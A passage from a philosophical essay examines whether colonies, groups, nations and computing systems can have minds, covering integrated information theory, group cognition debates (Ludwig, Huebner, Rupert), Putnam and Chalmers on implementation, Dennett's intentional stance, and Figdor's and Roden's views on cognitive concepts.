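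In the full ring, phi equals the number of units that the decisive cut disrupts, because a unit that loses an input becomes as unpredictable as a coin toss, which adds 1 bit to phi. That cut disrupts at least four units. Leaving out a unit, however, opens a gap in the ring, and a cut can then divide the remaining units in two while disrupting only one of them. This limits the phi of any 19 units in a ring of 20 to 3.8.

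Mayeux also proved that Φ grows very quickly with the size of the ring. Φ is above 26 million for a ring of 20 units and above 10^46 for a ring of 40.

The theorem proves that exclusion sets no upper limit on the size of a conscious system. It also weakens Tononi and Koch's reason for thinking that computers break up into smaller systems, because each unit in the ring takes input from only three units, however large the ring is.

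The theorem doesn't show that any real large system is a complex. Mayeux's units have no inner structure, make no errors and all update together, and nothing exists outside the ring. To decide whether an ant colony is a complex, the theory requires comparing it with the ants' brains. Even a ring of real switches would have to be compared with the smaller physical parts that make up the switches. The theorem also doesn't cover rings whose number of units is divisible by three, so it no longer applies if one unit is added to a ring of 20.

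The result also strengthens the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2014 objection that a simple grid of inactive logic gates could have an arbitrarily high Φ if it was large enough. Mayeux's figures for Φ are for a ring with every unit on, which never changes because three is an odd number. Forty working switches connected this way would therefore have a Φ of more than 10^46 while staying on. They would have to be able to turn off, because Albantakis and colleagues hold that a unit permanently fixed in one state contributes nothing.

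Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) reply to Aaronson in *Integrated information theory*, and their reply also applies to the ring. They deny that a high Φ simply means more consciousness. An inactive grid's experience would be something like an empty space, and its contents would never change. They suggest also measuring how much the contents vary over time and how complex they are, and an inactive grid would score very low on both. The reply makes the conclusion less absurd, but it still implies that a grid of working gates that does nothing has some experience.

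### Phi in groups of people and fish

Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, tried to measure phi in real groups. They first used recordings of 68 groups of four people who worked on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and memory tests. Some groups talked face to face and others typed messages. They noted only who was communicating at each moment, not the content. Groups with higher phi tended to do better across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.40 for the groups that talked, 0.35 for those that typed, and 0.37 for all groups combined.

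They then looked at the editors of 999 Wikipedia articles in the 30, 60 and 90 days before each article's quality rating changed. Groups that produced better articles tended to have higher phi. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.13, but it remained statistically significant after they controlled for the number of editors and edits.

Their last measurement used traffic on one internet backbone. They took a minute of data about every six months for six years, and sampled 100 machines at a time from the hundreds of thousands that were active. Phi rose over the period, after they adjusted for a change in recording equipment. It showed no significant trend when they picked the machines entirely at random, which they had expected because such machines seldom communicate with one another.

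The theory's formulas require complete rules for how a system moves from state to state. Engel and Malone had no such rules, so they used versions of phi that estimate the probabilities from recorded activity. They also couldn't test every way of dividing a large group in two, so for Wikipedia and the internet they split the system into its individual members. For articles with 14 editors or fewer, they could calculate phi with both kinds of split, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.83.

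Recorded activity can be misleading about causes. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) explains that two units can carry information about each other just because a third unit drives both. For example, a news story might prompt two editors to become active at the same time, even if neither reads the other's changes. Engel and Malone's results are good evidence that phi-like measures pick up something about teamwork, but not that the teams had experiences, because Engel and Malone never compared a group's phi with that of its members' brains.

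Engel and Malone say that whether groups are conscious is mainly a philosophical question, but they would like a version of the theory that weakens or drops exclusion, so that conscious people could belong to groups with some consciousness of their own. Such a version would need another way to limit the number of subjects. If every set with some phi were conscious, a group of ten people could contain more than a thousand subjects, even without counting the sets of neurons in their heads.

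Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, studied schools of two to five ayu, a small Japanese fish. They filmed each school for 10 to 15 minutes and classed a fish as "on" when it was close enough to another fish, had another fish in view and was turning fast enough. They calculated phi for many settings of these three conditions. Schools of four or five showed a pattern that schools of two or three did not, and Niizato and colleagues connect this difference with the appearance of leaders. Two more familiar measures of shared information did not show the difference, and neither did simulated fish.

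In an earlier version of the study (2018), Niizato and colleagues also classed a fish as "on" according to its distance from the centre of the school and how closely its direction matched the average. The break then came between two fish and three. A school's phi therefore depends on how the investigator describes the fish. They also treated each fish as a single switch, so we can't tell from their figures whether the school would have a higher phi than the brain of one of its fish.

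### Can anyone calculate phi?

Mayeux puts the limit of exact calculation at roughly a dozen units, because the number of sets and cuts grows so fast. Barrett and colleagues see a more basic problem, which faster computers would not solve. The formulas work only if a system's next state depends on its present state alone. Suppose an investigator describes an ant nest only by which ants are moving. What happens next may also depend on how long an alarm scent has been building up. Under the theory, she must compare every possible description of the nest, and the formulas give no definite answer for descriptions like this one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that phi is undefined for brains and other real physical systems.

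They therefore object when researchers claim to have "approximated" phi, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. They compare the existing measures with gross domestic product, which gives some indication of a country's standard of living although no formula connects the two. In simple simulated systems, the same change often raised one stand-in for phi and lowered another. The verdicts on nations, swarms and computers are thus informal judgements about which systems look more integrated.

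### One mind or two

Exclusion makes consciousness depend on very small differences. Tononi and Koch accept this and predict such a case in the human brain, whose two halves are connected by about 200 million nerve fibres. If someone gradually weakened these fibres, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. Under the theory, the puzzle of the ancillary mind therefore has a definite answer. There would be an exact number of subjects at every stage of connecting Aleph to the robots, and a slight improvement to one link could change that number from 201 to one.

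Engel and Malone find a version of this hard to accept. They imagine a democracy whose citizens are massively connected online, where each citizen's brain has a phi of 10 and the nation's phi rises from 9.9 to 10.1. According to the theory, every citizen would lose consciousness at once, although their brains would be working almost exactly as before. They would presumably go on voting and describing their feelings, so interviews could not reveal the change, which is a difficulty for a theory whose evidence comes largely from what people report.

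The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that exclusion also conflicts with the first axiom. If an experience exists for itself, it seems odd that it could stop because something outside it became more integrated. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom only makes an experience independent of any observer's point of view, and that outside matter can still affect it. The reply removes the contradiction but doesn't make the imagined democracy more plausible.

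### Whose experience the axioms describe

Albantakis and colleagues claim that their axioms hold for every conceivable experience. They defend unity, for example, by arguing that anyone who tries to imagine a non-unified experience ends up imagining two experiences. But the people doing the imagining all have human brains. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that conscious subjects may come in whole numbers only because of how vertebrate brains happen to be connected. If so, a creature with partly merged minds might not find unity or definite borders obvious.

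Barrett and colleagues defend the axioms as reasonable but concede that exclusion is not obvious from introspection. Exclusion is the most important axiom for large distributed systems because it rules out consciousness in nations that have some phi. The theory relies much less on the human mind than a test for memory or planning does, but its conclusion about nations still rests on human assumptions.

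### Tests on brains and the charge of pseudoscience

The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response. When people are awake, the response is varied and spreads widely. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or follows a stereotyped pattern. Doctors have used a measure based on this result to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues note that the result fits the theory but arguably also fits global workspace theory.

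Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested the two theories against each other. Supporters of both agreed in advance what would count as success or failure, and neutral teams ran the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letters while the researchers recorded their brain activity by three methods. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The researchers found no sustained synchrony there, although activity in those areas did reflect how long the image lasted. The burst of frontal activity that workspace theory predicts when an image disappears was also mostly missing.

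*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that the researchers declined to give a verdict on either theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, and that the mathematics is difficult to test directly. A supporter of integrated information theory could give up the claim about the back of the brain and keep phi. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in mice and non-human primates.

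In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, and critics set out their case at greater length in 2025. One complaint is that the theory leads to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is essentially everywhere. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory would have a trace of experience, much as matter one degree above absolute zero still contains some heat. But they deny that everything is conscious, since a heap of sand would not be. Barrett and colleagues think the theory implies that every piece of matter belongs to some conscious system, usually a tiny one. They don't count this against the theory, because in their view every position on consciousness looks implausible when examined closely. They also suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness".

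Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the theory from a weak one. This distinction seems more useful than an argument about the word "pseudoscience". The strong form is the claim that every experience, anywhere, is identical to integrated information. The weak form is only the claim that measures of integration help to explain differences in consciousness in particular experiments, such as those on sleep and anaesthesia. The evidence from brains supports the weak form and does not require the strong one, but only the strong form has consequences for a nation, an ant colony or a ring of switches.

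## What the definitions take for granted

The definitions of all six features, from thresholds to consciousness, rest on four assumptions, each of which has serious critics. They assume that a colony or a nation can itself have a mental feature, that the feature is the same kind of thing in a group as in an individual, and that the description is true of the system and not just convenient for an observer. They also assume that people can extend words they coined for themselves to such systems.

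### One outcome, many agents

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that when a group solves a problem, we shouldn't conclude that an additional mind solved it, just as we don't conclude that a fifth person lifted a piano when four people lift it together.

His argument starts with grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it separately, perhaps at an audition, so that there were several performances with one singer each. It can also mean that we sang together, so that there was one performance and each of us was an agent of it. Neither reading involves a further singer called "we". The analysis also covers tasks that no member could do alone. "We lifted the piano" means that the piano went up once and each of us helped raise it.

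Ludwig uses this to reject the inference that a group plans because it solved a puzzle that an individual would have to plan to solve. The same reasoning would imply that the four people together form an agent with huge biceps.

Theiner and two colleagues had relied on a more careful principle, which counts a group's process as cognitive if the same process would be cognitive inside someone's head. Ludwig replies that this depends on what "the same process" means. If it means only that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, the principle ignores what happens in between, which was the behaviourists' mistake. If it includes the details of what happens in between, we have to imagine a crowd's negotiations going on inside a head, and we can't say whether those would be cognitive without already knowing whether such negotiations are cognitive.

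A group is also not a thinker just because it can do what no member can. Suppose three people spend their lives on a problem, one after another, and the last solves it. None could have solved it alone, but they were never alive at the same time, so it is hard to see who the group thinker could have been.

Ludwig also denies that ants solve problems by following trails. He holds that solving a problem requires representing it as a problem and trying to solve it. People who cross a lawn tend to follow tracks that others have worn, and the resulting network of paths can come close to the shortest possible total length. In his view, the walkers have not solved a problem, just as someone who stumbles on buried treasure has not solved the problem of paying off a mortgage. Natural selection may explain why ants follow trails, but Ludwig thinks such explanations are attractive because they remove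 the need to attribute a goal to anyone.

Ludwig's argument shows that sentences like "the firm solved it" are poor evidence of a group mind, not that firms lack minds. He accepts that group minds are possible in principle. His standard for problem-solving also doesn't apply to every feature. People judge distances without setting out to solve a problem, and a shoal might perceive a light gradient in the same way. A threshold requires even less, only that the whole system respond. Humour and consciousness are more vulnerable to his argument, because something has to be fooled by the mistake or have the experience.

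### Specialists who pool their results

*Distributing cognition* (Huebner 2008) defends collective mentality against the broad agreement that talk of group minds isn't literally true. Huebner's later book, *Macrocognition*, gives conditions for a group to have a mind, which Deborah Tollefsen sets out in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The group must contain units that each specialise in one kind of task, and local links must combine their results. The units also need a "trading language", which lets them build a complex representation together without access to how the others produced their parts. The group as a whole must pursue goals flexibly.

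Crime-scene teams are among his better candidates. One specialist might identify a fingerprint while another works out the path of a bullet, and neither needs to understand the other's methods. Together they produce an account of the crime, which can affect where the team looks next.

The stock market fails Huebner's conditions. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped build and launch it. Three of the share prices stabilised during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The journalist James Surowiecki took this to mean that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner replies that the traders' own judgements explain the fall, and that the market did nothing more sophisticated than they did.

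Huebner also excludes groups that only carry out the plans of a few powerful people. According to Bill Wringe's 2015 review of *Macrocognition*, this rules out the Manhattan Project, which Huebner thinks served J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals. Particle physics at CERN qualifies, but research in molecular biology does not.

Huebner's conditions partly answer Ludwig, because people lifting a piano have no specialised findings to combine. Huebner also thinks an individual mind is itself a network of limited and mostly unconscious specialists, so having many contributors can't by itself rule out a subject. Ludwig agrees, but doubts that real teams have anything more than many contributors. He compares a plan spread across several people to a house design spread across the blueprints for different floors, with no extra mind that holds the whole design. The comparison isn't quite fair to Huebner,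 since the specialists' findings affect one another and blueprints don't. But if every detective reads the finished account, their own beliefs are enough to explain the next search. Huebner would have a stronger case if the account guided what everyone did although nobody ever read all of it.

The conditions are harder to apply to insects. Huebner credits honeybee colonies with a minimal mind, whose states both describe a situation and prompt a response but don't amount to beliefs. Yet the rules that scout bees follow look fairly simple, and Huebner denies that termite colonies have representations because termites follow simple rules.

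### The same kind of thing?

The philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that the states cognitive scientists discover in individuals exist anywhere else. He first made this argument about notebooks, which some philosophers count as part of their owner's memory. People who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new pairing for the first word. Notebooks don't show this effect, because the owner can write down the new pair as easily as the old one. Human memory and notebooks both store information, but the detailed findings about human memory don't apply to notebooks, so Rupert sees no reason to treat the two as one scientific kind.

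Like the notebook, a firm's customer database can replace an old address without interference, even if the staff keep writing to the old one out of habit. Rupert has also argued that group states add nothing to the explanation of what a group does, because the members' own states already account for it. Wringe adds that there may be few interesting general truths about Huebner's examples of collective cognition, because they depend on very specific arrangements.

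Psychophysical laws are only slight evidence against Rupert. If people and honeybee swarms obeyed the same laws, a finding about one would carry over to the other. But even very simple circuits can follow Piéron's law of reaction times, and things of different kinds can follow equations of the same form, as a cooling cup of coffee and a decaying lump of radium do. Weber's law also has little support from real colonies. The laws suggest that people and swarms may accumulate evidence in similar ways, but not that they share perception.

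A cluster of effects that don't all follow from one equation would be more persuasive, and hard for Rupert to dismiss. For example, suppose an ant colony learned to expect food at one entrance after a certain scent, and then took longer than an untrained colony to learn a different entrance. If the delay came from the ants' trails and not from individual memories, it would resemble interference in human memory.

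Rabb and Sloman propose that the representations people need for ordinary cognition are collective, with each person holding only a small part of the relevant information. If they are right, some of what psychologists attribute to individuals belongs partly to groups. But their claim is about where human knowledge is held, and it doesn't show that a colony's memory works like a person's.

Even if Rupert is right, a colony can still satisfy a functional definition, but we lose a reason to infer one feature from another. People usually remember things better when they have attended to them, but if attention in a colony is a different kind of thing, finding it gives us no reason to expect memory as well. Stoljar makes a similar point in his "science of Tuesdays" objection to broad definitions of introspection.

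### Can a rock run a program?

A functional definition requires a system to have a certain organisation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this requirement excludes nothing, because every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, a rock would have the functional organisation of both an alarmed ant colony and a person.

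Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's argument before rejecting it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Now take a program that alternates between two states, A and B:

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
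|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's physical state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Program's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for any program without inputs, however complicated.

Chalmers replies that a program specifies what *would* happen as well as what does. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't in the table. Most programs also have states they don't enter on a particular run, and Putnam's mapping doesn't include them.

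These demands are easy to meet. An object needs only a "clock", a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers concludes that programs without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can run in only one way.

Including inputs in the definition helps, but not enough. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as running the second machine's program. Functionalism would then come close to behaviourism, because almost any two systems that behaved alike would count as organised alike.

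Chalmers's solution is to describe a program's state as a list of the states of separate parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the object and respond correctly to every combination of the others' states, including combinations that never occur. An object could fake this only if each part kept a record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, making them about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such an object is still logically possible and thinks his account needs a further condition to exclude it.

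His requirement suits large distributed systems well, because their parts are already in different places. It also requires more than matching a model to recorded behaviour. To test the two-stage model of the heated ant nest, for example, experimenters would have to excite some of the ants and see whether the rest responded as the equation predicts.

Observers still have some choice in how to describe a system. Chalmers accepts that one object can run several programs, and that a single machine might therefore support two minds. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that accounts like Chalmers's allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. A colony might then be alarmed under one correct description and calm under another, and a functional definition alone would not tell us which description to use.

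In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. The appeal seems right for many features. For example, a smoke detector is a smoke detector even when there is no smoke, because of how it would respond to smoke. The appeal is harder to defend for experience. If an engineer cuts an idle link in a conscious network, the cut changes how the network would respond in other circumstances without changing anything it is actually doing. Chalmers reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin finds it implausible that such a cut could change an experience. Chalmers's reply to Putnam is therefore a better defence of functional definitions of perception and attention than of a functional theory of consciousness.

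### When a useful pattern is enough

Daniel Dennett instead asks whether we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He calls this strategy the intentional stance. A chess player uses it against a computer when they ask what the computer is trying to capture and ignore its circuits. Dennett holds that if the strategy works well across a wide range of behaviour, the system really is an intentional agent, whatever is inside it.

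The rock also fails this test, but for a different reason. To know which of its states to label "A" at 12:04, we first have to work out what the program does at 12:04, so the mapping never predicts anything. By contrast, someone who assumes that a honeybee swarm wants a good nest site can often predict which site it will choose without following any individual bee. Levin and Resnik's test for goals is similar.

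*Radical Ascent* points out that if beliefs are purely instruments of prediction, as Dennett often seems to treat them, then no discovery about an organism's mechanisms could show that it had no beliefs, provided it behaved in the right way. Huebner also finds Dennett's stance too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish a group with a mind from a crowd whose members' attitudes just add up. He uses it to identify what a group does, and then looks for the mechanism.

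Tollefsen thinks Huebner gives up on the stance too quickly, because interpreting someone involves more than predicting what they will do next. When investigators ask whether a company is legally to blame, they try to establish what it knew and why it acted, and she suspects that this fails when the company had no unified point of view. Wringe adds that people who had to deal with a Manhattan Project laboratory might have had good reason to treat it as an agent, even if its structure served Oppenheimer's goals.

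These are good reasons to keep the intentional stance for companies, which can explain their actions and answer for them. The reasons are weaker for ants, because someone who only predicted when a hot nest would empty could not tell whether the ants influenced one another or each fled on their own.

### Which scheme a word belongs to

Some disputes about colonies and nations may be partly about words. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (Figdor, 2023) describes three conceptual schemes that researchers use, often without saying which one they are using.

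The human scheme takes human abilities as the standard, so other species have at best a lesser or "proto" version. People don't treat vision this way. An owl has vision, not proto-vision, and it is blind if it loses the sight normal for owls. The cybernetic scheme defines cognition as information processing in systems that control themselves by feedback, whatever they are made of. The phylogenetic scheme defines cognitive abilities as biologists define other evolved traits, by separating a trait that many species share from each species' version of it, without treating any one version as the standard. For example, a bat's wing and a monkey's arm are both forelimbs.

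Figdor's main example is episodic memory, the memory of past experiences. Some birds of the crow family, including scrub jays, hide food and later recall what they hid, where and when. The psychologist Endel Tulving denied that this was true episodic memory, which he thought required a form of self-awareness that only humans have. Some researchers dropped this requirement, but that made it harder to distinguish remembering an event from knowing a fact. Clayton and Russell (2009) instead revised the requirement, suggesting that the essential part is recalling an event from one's own position in space. Their proposal is speculative, but it lets researchers investigate whether scrub jays have episodic memory without settling the question by definition.

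Whether an ant colony has memory depends on the scheme. It has no true memory under the human scheme, but under the cybernetic one it does if past events change how it responds. The question is open under the phylogenetic scheme, and biologists would also have to decide whether memory is a trait of colonies or of ants. The phylogenetic scheme can't classify a nation or a computer around a star, because neither is on the tree of life, so anyone who rejects the human scheme has only the cybernetic one left.

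Two people who disagree about whether a nation remembers may therefore just be using different schemes. But Figdor thinks part of the disagreement is real, because nobody yet knows which biological details matter to cognition. If some do, the cybernetic scheme may identify something real in nations that differs from memory in animals.

### Human origin and human content

A concept that people learned from their own case can also describe other systems. The definition of a sensory threshold refers only to an input, a response and a probability, so Gal and Kronauer could use it to discover an effect of colony size that studying human skin would not have suggested.

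Belief may be harder to define without a human model. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change any part of itself, however small, in any way and still be an agent with the same power. If the taste of milk brought back an unpleasant memory, the agent could find the physical link between them and remove it, whereas a person might need hours of therapy.

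Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent, one that can redesign itself, would have no use for beliefs and desires in understanding itself. He borrows a premise from the philosopher Donald Davidson that no strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones. The agent therefore can't reliably predict how a physical change will affect its beliefs. Rough generalisations from past changes won't help much, because its design may be quite different next time. Nor can it assume, as a person can, that it will go on believing something until it finds evidence against it, because its next alteration might delete the belief whatever the evidence. Other agents would have the same difficulty predicting it, so they and the agent would all need some other vocabulary to describe it.

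The argument depends heavily on Davidson's premise, which someone who expects science to find reliable laws linking brains and beliefs can reject. The agent might also test each change on a copy of itself, or leave most of its beliefs alone so that it can carry out its plans. Belief would then remain a useful concept during the stable periods.

If Roden is right about agents that alter themselves freely, a definition of belief would not fit them even after we removed its references to people. The concept of belief is useful because minds like ours change fairly slowly, and often in response to evidence. Ant colonies and nations can't redesign themselves at will, so his argument doesn't count against attributing beliefs to them. His argument could apply to a Matrioshka Brain that rewrote its own shells, since knowing what it believed at one moment might not help us predict what it would do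 at the next.
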